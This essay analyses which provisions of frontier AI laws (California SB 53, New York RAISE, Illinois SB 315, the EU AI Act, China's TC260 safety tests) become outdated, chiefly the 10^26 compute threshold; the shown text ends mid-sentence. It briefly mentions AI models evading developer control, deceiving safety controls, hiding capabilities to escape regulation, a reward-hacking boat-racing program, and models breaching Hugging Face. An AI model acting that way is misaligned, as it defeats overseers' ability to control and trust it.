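# Which Rules for Frontier AI Go Out of Date Slowest

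## What makes a rule about frontier AI go out of date

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Since 2024 the European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws that put duties on the companies that build these models. The state laws aim mainly at rare but very large harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to make. Because the models change every few months and legislatures return to a statute only every few years, if at all, a rule written around the models of 2025 can stay binding long after it has stopped doing what its drafters wanted. Some kinds of rule reach that point much sooner than others.

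Many of the duties in these laws are prescriptive requirements, which name the specific act a company must perform or the specific property its model must have, instead of setting a goal and letting the company decide how to meet it. Some are process rules, which govern the conduct of people and organisations, such as reporting, publishing, keeping records and not retaliating. California's order to report serious incidents within 15 days is an example. Others are technical specifications, which govern the model itself or the way its developer tests it. The "kill switch" in SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was a technical specification. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules for frontier developers and finds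 no kill switch in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

### The four laws and where they stand

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a written protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Every frontier developer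 must publish a short report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents and not punish certain whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) took longer to settle. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the Act close to SB 53, with two tiers of developer and heavier duties on the larger ones. It still differs from SB 53 in its deadline for reporting an incident, which is 72 hours according to CSIS, and in its rulemaking. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes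 how a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act. That power may let the office adjust details without a new statute, while California has no equivalent for its main definitions.

Illinois followed in early July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Act's one major new requirement is that developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that this duty applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and that repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start date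 for the disclosure and whistleblower duties and 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits. As of December 2026, California's is the only one of the three state laws in force.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is much broader, and only part of it concerns frontier models. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. As adopted, the Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2025 and the European Commission's power to fine developers to start on 2 August 2026. A Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, gives the details, and its safety chapter calls for a document much like California's framework. CSIS found that the European regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any state law in America. Officials can also designate a model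 as risky even if it falls below a numerical threshold.

Congress could preempt the state laws, and a clause in SB 53 says the law does not apply where federal law preempts it. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. President Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration finds onerous. In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, put forward a draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). No federal statute had passed by mid-November, when the Cato Institute's Londono (2026) wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill from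 the incoming Congress would have to survive a presidential veto. The privacy group EPIC maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). If EPIC is right, only Congress and the courts can override them. Either could end a state law suddenly, but a law that ends that way has not gone out of date in the sense that matters here.

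### What counts as catastrophic

Much of SB 53 depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by making, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

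The definition also excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in similar form, lawful activities of the federal government, and falls in a company's share price. A model that autonomously causes $900 million of damage falls outside the definition, as does one that causes slow harm across thousands of small incidents. The American bills that CSIS compared all set similar thresholds, somewhere above 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU also counts disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

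### The parts of a rule

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report any critical safety incident involving its frontier models to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. This requirement depends on the technology more than its procedural wording suggests.

| Part of the rule | In this sentence | What gives it meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage threshold (whom it binds) | A "frontier developer" with "frontier models" | A count of the computing operations used in training |
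| Trigger (what sets the duty going) | Discovery of a "critical safety incident" | A list of four kinds of event, such as a loss of control that causes injury |
| Duty (the act itself) | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | Ordinary words |
| Standard of content (what the act must contain) | The date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether internal use was involved | A separate list in the same part of the statute |

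A process rule can fail for technical reasons even when the act it requires still makes sense. "Fifteen days" will mean the same thing in 2036 as it does now, but "frontier model" may not, because the statute defines it using a technical specification, more than 10^26 operations, inside a process rule. The list of incidents also depends on the technical assumptions that a model has weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that someone could steal, and that the developer runs controls that a model might deceive.

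### Four ways a rule stops working

A rule can go out of date because it no longer covers the models that matter. California's legislature anticipated this in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be needed. The law's duties could still be sound at that point but apply to the wrong companies.

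A rule can go out of date because its trigger does not cover an important event. California officials concluded that a reporting duty less than seven months old did not apply to the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by models from OpenAI. SB 53 also requires a report when a developer "deploys" a model, which the statute defines as making it available to a third party. A company that keeps its best model for its own staff never deploys it, so that report never falls due. SB 53 covers part of this gap by also requiring large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The more work companies do with unreleased models, the more the state has to rely on these summaries.

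A rule can also go out of date because of the measure it requires. Suppose a law obliged developers to fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. The law might have looked reasonable in 2023, but it would still require that method after developers had found a safer one. A model could also satisfy the law while being more dangerous than any model its drafters had seen. The law would still cover the right companies and apply at the right moment, but compliance would no longer be good evidence of safety.

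Finally, companies can fully comply with a rule without changing what they do. California and the EU both require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that these summaries will not make developers accountable while the practices, standards and rationales behind the data stay hidden. A disclosure can be useless from its first day, without any change in technology. It has gone out of date only if readers could once learn something about risk from the disclosed fact and no longer can.

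All four failures are easy to confuse with a rule that was too narrow when it passed. One test is whether the rule would have worked if the technology hadn't changed. SB 53's whistleblower chapter fails that test. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies, and the final text covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The chapter doesn't cover an engineer on another team who discovers a danger, though California's general whistleblower law may still help. This gap existed when Newsom signed the bill, and it would remain even if nobody trained another model. Updating the law more often won't fix a defect like this unless someone also decides to widen the coverage.

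### Specific rules, general principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case against writing detailed rules too early. A regulator can set a high-level principle, for instance that frontier systems should be safe and secure, or a specific rule, for instance that developers must test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. With a specific rule, developers know in advance what compliance requires, and the regulator can enforce it more easily. But specific rules can date quickly, and they invite box-ticking, where a company satisfies the wording without asking whether its model is safe. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who does not yet know which conduct would reduce the risk, but they leave companies less certain of what they must do and cost more to enforce.

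Principles and specific rules are two ends of a spectrum, and the right point on it can differ between requirements and change over time. For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely watch how developers apply them, and urgently building up regulators' own expertise. They recommend making the rules more specific later. Their advice rests on seven stated assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that safety practices are young, that developers are best placed to improve those practices but lack the right incentives, and that regulators are better at judging a company's methods than at writing detailed rules. They say that readers who reject these assumptions may have reason to prefer an approach that relies more on rules.

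The assumption about young practices is somewhat out of date. CSIS found the same four obligations in all nine frameworks it compared: have a safety protocol, publish it, assess risks, and reduce them. This shows agreement about which documents a company should have and which steps it should take. A technical specification needs agreement about which safeguards work, and the CSIS finding is much weaker evidence of that.

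Whether a specific rule goes out of date depends on what it specifies. "Report within 15 days" is about as specific as a rule can be, and no new training method will make it obsolete, but a rule that names a training method goes out of date when developers change methods. The warning about obsolescence therefore applies fully to technical specifications, and to the technical definitions inside process rules, but much less to the process duty itself. Schuett and colleagues allow for this, since they accept that some requirements could take the form of rules from the start. The concern about box-ticking still applies to process duties, because a company can tick the box on a report as easily as on a test.

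### When the proxy and the purpose come apart

*The governance misspecification problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, offers an explanation of why technical wording goes out of date so easily. Lawmakers often cannot state or measure what they care about, so they regulate a proxy, something easier to observe that usually goes along with it. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a proxy for safe driving. Some people drive safely at 60 and others drive dangerously at 40, but drivers and police can both check a speed against the limit, and that benefit often outweighs the errors.

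The institute borrows the term "misspecified" from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that boats would earn points by finishing the race. Instead, the program scored more by circling through the same bonuses. A legal rule is similarly misspecified when its effects, after courts interpret it and officials enforce it, fail to serve its purpose. It may be underinclusive and miss conduct it should cover, or overinclusive and cover conduct it should leave alone. Misspecification is broader than obsolescence because careless drafting can cause it as well as new technology.

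The institute's clearest case of an underinclusive rule is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. American record companies and makers of taping equipment had argued for years over whether people could legally copy music at home. Congress settled the dispute by allowing the copies and adding a royalty to the price of digital recording equipment. It assumed that digital audio tape recorders would soon be common in homes, and it defined the recordings covered by the Act to exclude anything stored on a computer hard drive. But people began keeping their music on computers, and less than six years after the Act passed, the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player. A federal appeals court held that the Act did not apply because the Rio copied from a hard drive. The judges acknowledged that their reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

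The exclusion was in the text from the beginning, but it did little harm while people copied music with tape decks, so by the stand-still test this counts as obsolescence rather than bad drafting. The drafters still deserve some of the blame, because they built a detailed scheme around one device that hardly anyone owned.

Broader wording can help a rule keep up with technology, but it can also extend the rule to things lawmakers never meant to regulate, as happened with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The act banned any "technology, product, service, device" designed mainly to break the encryption on copyrighted works. One of its architects said the target was "black boxes", physical gadgets for pirates. Those gadgets never arrived, and pirates shared free software instead. Courts applied the ban to the programs and even to web links leading to them, which brought the law into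 conflict with constitutional protection for free speech.

The institute suggests modest remedies: using fewer proxies, reviewing rules often and updating them quickly, and stating each rule's purpose in its text to guide courts.

### The case for making companies disclose

Another group of writers thinks that a legislature can sidestep much of this by requiring information instead of safeguards. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a study from academics at Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and recommended public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation and the reporting of incidents. SB 53 followed three months later. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls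 mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. (A duty to publish is itself prescriptive in the sense used above. Bailey's contrast is really with rules about the technology.)

A disclosure law requires a company to publish its current practices, so when testing methods change, the next document describes the new ones and nobody has to amend the statute. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie study of how California should carry out SB 53, describes a dilemma in which acting early risks entrenching ineffective policies and waiting risks serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for better laws later. The study isn't neutral, since its lead writer and several others also worked on the California report. Even so, it lists a good deal still to do. The state needs a stronger supply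 of evaluators and has to make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

That list points to a weakness in disclosure laws. Letting companies supply the content keeps the rule current, but it also means the law sets hardly any minimum for that content. If nobody has the skill or access to check the documents, a disclosure law ends in the failure that Orr describes. That failure can go unnoticed for years because the documents keep arriving on time, whereas people can see when a test named in a law has gone out of date.

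Disclosure rules still have to specify who must disclose. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advise lawmakers to plan for changing both the number and, if necessary, what it measures. California adopted a weak form of this. The signing notice from the Governor of California (2025) promises yearly recommendations on updating the law in light of technological developments. The statute is narrower. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must advise on three definitions, "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", all of which are coverage thresholds. This requirement doesn't cover the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, on which the triggers depend. The department also can't change any definitions itself. Earlier drafts let the attorney general rewrite them, as the Future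 of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) recounts, but the final bill left that to the legislature.

The department must also consider whether a company can tell before training if the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Those criteria favour a single number that a developer can calculate in advance, even if another measure would track the danger more closely.

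## The training-compute threshold

SB 53 already uses such a number. A general-purpose model counts as a "frontier model" if its training uses more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). A company that has never started to train such a model doesn't have to publish or report anything under the Act, however dangerous its models are. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so if the threshold stops covering the right models, the process rules of all three states will fail together.

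### Where the number came from

President Joe Biden introduced the threshold of 10^26 training operations into American policy in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to report to the federal government. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the order contained two definitions. The main one listed dangerous abilities, such as making it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon, and the order directed the Department of Commerce to add technical conditions. Until it did, a placeholder definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. No model on the market had reached 10^26 then, and Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, sees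 no strong technical basis for the figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Californian legislators had already borrowed the placeholder.

California legislators first borrowed the compute threshold for SB 1047, and drafts of the bill show two different ways of keeping it from going out of date. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The second clause would have covered efficient models trained with less computing. After opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced that clause with a cost floor, so that a model had to pass 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million to train. As computing gets cheaper, such a floor exempts models that the compute threshold alone would have covered.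 The final bill would have let a state agency change the number of operations from 2027, but not the $100 million.

SB 53 has neither addition. New York's first version of RAISE had a cost floor, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered models that took more than $5 million of computing to make by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output to give it similar abilities. The amendments of March 2026 removed the floor, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that they also dropped distilled models. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now matches California's, as does the one in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A bipartisan draft in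 the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, also uses 10^26.

The EU set a threshold ten times lower and uses it only as grounds for a presumption. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents* on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

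### What counts towards the total

SB 53 counts the operations in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. This was sensible, because counting only the initial run would have missed more of the computation each year. Leicht observed in *A Moving Target* that by mid-2025 developers were doing a lot of reinforcement learning on top of that run.

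The wording still leaves gaps. In AGORA's copy of the Act, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power on the model. A company that downloads another firm's frontier model and fine-tunes it with little additional computing power is therefore probably not a frontier developer, even though training its product took more than 10^26 operations in total. The definition also doesn't settle whether a smaller model's total includes the computing power a larger model used to write its training examples.

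Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of data it learned from can estimate the total with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words that it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more, which gives the formula's factor of six. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same as the estimate from the research group Epoch AI. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters on each token, and only those go into the formula, so a developer can build a much bigger model with the same training compute.

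Take two imaginary models, A and B, on either side of the line, and a much smaller one, C.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Frontier model under SB 53? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 900 billion | 20 trillion | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes |
| B | 800 billion | 20 trillion | 9.6 × 10^25 | No |
| B after reinforcement learning that takes 5 × 10^24 operations | 800 billion | 20 trillion, plus the extra training | 1.01 × 10^26 | Yes |
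| C, distilled from A | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | No |

The extra training puts B over the threshold, as the drafters intended. But suppose B's developer skips that step and has A generate 2 trillion of B's 20 trillion training tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so A would use 3.6 × 10^24 operations. Even if a court counted them, B's total would be 9.96 × 10^25, just under the threshold. If A generated all 10 trillion of C's training tokens, C's total on the same count would be 2.4 × 10^25, about a quarter of the threshold.

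B's developer could also let it work for longer on each answer. A direct answer of 500 tokens takes B about 8 × 10^14 operations. If B first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the computation rises a hundredfold, to about 8 × 10^16 operations, and on problems in mathematics or programming B may then do as well as A does when A answers at once. None of this counts towards the threshold because it isn't training, although a billion such answers would use nearly as much computing as B's whole training. A's developer can do the same with A, but once ability depends on both kinds of computing, counting only one is a poorer guide to which model is more capable.

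How close B or C would come to A depends on the task and can't be worked out from the arithmetic. Maldonado thinks distilled models inherit much of the larger model's behaviour for a fraction of the training compute. If so, a model below the threshold could behave much like one above it.

### Too many models, and too few

Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26, at about 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would be over the line by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projection extends past trends in investment, chip performance, the length of training runs and the way developers spread their computing across models. It is sensitive to the investment trend and to how many developers keep up with it:

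| Scenario | Models over 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment levels off, and few developers stay at the frontier | about 10 | 61 |
| Past trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Investment booms and spreads across many developers | about 80 | 528 |

These figures include each base model once, however many versions developers build on it, and leave out models that are never released. The state laws also cover unreleased models, so the number that meets the legal definition could be much higher.

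Firm counts for 2026 are scarce. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's note from the middle of the year, puts the number over 10^26 at "only a handful". That seems closer to Epoch's low scenario than its middle one, but it is a passing remark, and many developers don't publish their training compute. More models exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25. Epoch had identified 33 by about mid-2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the research organisation GovAI, projects between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

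Growth in the number of models is a limited problem because the duties fall on companies. If 15 developers produce 200 models, the state still has only 15 developers to deal with. The burden becomes serious when small firms and universities can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, and on current trends the largest runs will far exceed that threshold. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, estimated that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of publication. Starting from Grok-3, that would be several thousand times the legal threshold.

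Capable models can fall below the threshold. Epoch estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, took 6.4 × 10^25 operations, and that training GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25. If those estimates are right, neither would have been a frontier model under SB 53, though both were among the leading models of their time. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability, so models with the abilities that worried the drafters in 2025 will fall further and further below 10^26. SB 53 encourages but does not require the companies it covers to report incidents involving their smaller models.

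A fixed compute threshold therefore goes out of date in two ways that need opposite corrections. If the law is meant to cover the most advanced models at any given time, legislators should raise the threshold as training runs grow. If it is meant to cover any model that could help to kill 50 people, they should lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. No single number can serve both aims for long. SB 53 partly reflects both, since its definition of catastrophic risk describes a fixed level of harm, while its review clause requires officials to keep the definition of "frontier model" up to date with the frontier.

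### Why lawmakers still use it

In April 2025, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) commented on a draft of the report that California's Governor Newsom had commissioned. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) cautioned that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete, but still defended them, arguing that they help keep a policy narrow and proportionate.

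Compute is a practical threshold because a developer can calculate it in advance. The company knows roughly how many chips it will run and for how long, so it can tell before training starts whether the law will apply, whereas nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. *Legal Considerations* adds that compute is difficult to manipulate and tracks performance more closely than the number of parameters or the size of the dataset does. The paper also points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that a definition relying on a proxy for a proxy can easily fail to serve its purpose.

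An inspector who can see a company's training records can check the compute figure, which supporters cite as another advantage, but checking is much harder for anyone else. Epoch thinks that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, which could put it on either side of the legal threshold. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch often estimates the total from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known totals, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It gave no figure for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, because their scores depend partly on computation done while answering. The use of such computation is making training compute both harder to check from outside and less informative.

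The $500 million revenue test for "large" developers ages differently from the compute threshold, because accountants already measure revenue and changes in architecture or training method don't affect what the word means. Amendments in July 2025 had proposed a figure of $100 million (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). New York originally sorted companies by their spending on computing, but the final version adopted California's revenue figure instead, according to Cooley.

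At 3 per cent inflation, the $500 million revenue threshold would lose about a quarter of its real value in a decade. In Epoch's middle scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year, so a compute threshold would fall by the same proportion relative to the largest run in about ten weeks. This comparison somewhat overstates how well a revenue threshold lasts, because AI companies' sales are growing much faster than prices. A more serious weakness is that revenue measures what a company can afford to do about risk, and only loosely how much risk it creates. A start-up with billions from investors and no sales yet would escape the heavier duties.

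Revenue can't make up for a compute threshold that has failed, either, because SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to meet both tests. A company with $50 billion in sales that trains every model with at most 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier developer at all, large or otherwise.

### Other ways to decide who is covered

Maldonado would have Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it current. This fits the laws' purpose more directly, because it would cover a distilled model that could help make a weapon and exclude a huge model that couldn't. But it would be hard to apply. Leicht argues that a condition of this kind will be either so vague that companies can't tell whether it covers them, or so specific that they can train towards it or have a model hide its ability to stay out of scope. Capability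 definitions also do badly on the criteria in California's review clause, since nobody can apply such a definition before training. Somebody would also have to choose the tests, which may go out of date faster than the 10^26 threshold has.

The EU's AI Act combines a compute threshold with judgement. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to belong in the systemic-risk category, but its developer can rebut the presumption by showing that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, based on seven criteria that include the model's size, its benchmark results and how many people use it. Because the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, the category changes as those models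 improve, even if the threshold stays the same.

This looks like the best design now in law, because officials can correct for an outdated number one model at a time. But it depends on their having the staff and the will to do so. If GovAI's forecast is right, the Commission may have to hear arguments about a hundred or more models by the end of 2028, while also searching for undeclared dangerous models below the threshold. California's officials have no comparable power to exempt models above the threshold or add models below it.

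A third approach is to regulate companies rather than individual models. The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026) describes a proposed ballot initiative for a state commission with authority over "frontier AI companies", identified by their scale and their research activity in California. Such a law could cover a frontier company's distilled and unreleased models without anyone counting training operations. It would still need a measure of scale, and it could miss a small group that builds something dangerous from another company's work.

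The state government went further on 18 November 2026. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends state-set baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow. A rule that covers every company has no coverage threshold to go out of date. But SB 53's findings mention sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, and if legislators still want that, they will have to set a threshold, even if it only determines how strict the standards are for different companies.

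### Who can change the number

All four laws provide for some kind of update.

| Law | What officials review | First review due | Who can change the number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Three definitions of who is covered | 1 January 2027, then yearly | The legislature |
| New York RAISE | The whole Act | 1 January 2028, then yearly | The legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 | The whole Act | 1 January 2029, then yearly | The legislature |
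| EU AI Act | The thresholds, benchmarks and indicators | When necessary | The European Commission |

California's review comes first but has the narrowest scope. Officials in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of their laws, including the definition of a reportable incident. New York's new office can also make rules, but *Legal Considerations* points out that a regulation can usually clarify a statutory definition but not override it. The office could perhaps decide how to count the compute used in distillation, but it probably couldn't replace the 10^26 threshold.

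So far California's clause has led to a consultation. The California Department of Technology invited comments on the three definitions through its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page and stopped accepting them at the start of June 2026. In August the State of California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no report. The November recommendations came from a different body, the Government Operations Agency, and are not the review the statute requires. Ziosi and colleagues' Carnegie study lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages risk for years.

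The 10^26 threshold may be harder to change because the department must align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. If Congress passed the House draft unchanged and left the state laws alone, the department would have a statutory reason to recommend keeping the number even if its own evidence supported a different one.

The Commission's power under Article 51(3) is much stronger. It can amend the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware, without reopening the AI Act. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reported that in July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. LexisNexis'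 *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note, reported that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, while work on the systemic-risk criteria had slipped down the list.

That order of priorities is a little odd, since the criteria would let officials catch a dangerous model below the threshold. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) found that the Commission had still not committed to any change, though experts and national governments had asked for one. Tens of models were about to pass the threshold, which dated from 2023, and the Commission's power to fine developers was due to begin four months later.

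## Prescribed tests and pass rates

Officials can roughly estimate what a model can do from its training compute. To learn more, they can order its developer to test it, but they must then decide how much of the test to specify in the rule. China specified nearly everything, including the number of questions and the score a model needs. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state-of-the-art" evaluations and leaves the choice of tests to the developer.

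### China's question bank

A company that files a generative AI service with the Chinese authorities should include a safety assessment. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, sets out the method and lists 31 risks that a model's answer may contain. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion and promoting terrorism. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter for services with higher safety needs, such as medical information.

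The company writes its own banks of questions to bring out these risks, draws random samples from them and scores the model's answers.

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety of answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
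| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

For the safety test, the company scores one sample by hand, one with a list of keywords and one with a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories), and it needs 90 per cent on each. The two refusal tests are well designed together, because a model that refuses everything would pass one and fail the other. The questions the model should answer cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every question on a sensitive subject.

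Only some of these numbers are binding. TC260 distinguishes between what a company "shall" do and what it "should" do, and missing a "should" doesn't affect the overall result. The sample sizes and pass rates are "shall" provisions, while the bank sizes and the monthly refresh of the questions are "should" provisions. A company that hasn't updated its bank for a year has broken only a vaguer duty to update it "in a timely manner". TC260 also left a little room for new methods. A company that departs from the document must record that it doesn't conform, but it can attach proof that its own method is just as safe.

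A national standard, GB/T 45654, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, keeps the 90 per cent pass rate among its main requirements. The sizes of the banks, the monthly refresh and the 95 and 5 per cent refusal rates all moved to an appendix headed "for Reference". The main text still requires models to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, but it sets no figure. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how fast they update their models.

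The drafters kept the 90 per cent score as a requirement but made the number and freshness of the questions advisory. This seems the wrong way round, because the score can't be interpreted without knowing about the questions.

### What 90 per cent leaves out

The pass rate is an average over all the risks. The appendix recommends at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the others. These minimums total 1,130, and the company can choose the other 870 questions in the 2,000-question bank. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 questions on a risk that has 50 in the bank. Since a model can give up to 100 bad answers and still pass, it could fail every question on terrorism and about 75 on other risks without failing the test.

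Companies can also train for the test. The Standardization Administration of China suggests, as an example of a safety measure, that they build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then retest it. This is a sensible way to make a model safer. But the instructions for building the assessment bank don't include a rule to keep its questions out of training, and if the same questions are used for both training and assessment, the score mostly shows how well the model has learned them.

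The test fits agents worst of all. An agent is a model that uses tools, for instance by running commands or sending messages, and decides what to do next from the results, sometimes for hours. The Chinese test puts one question and scores one answer. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one step out of every 1,000. Anyone who scored its steps separately would give it 99.9 per cent. Over a task of 2,000 steps, if the failures are independent, the chance of at least one harmful step is

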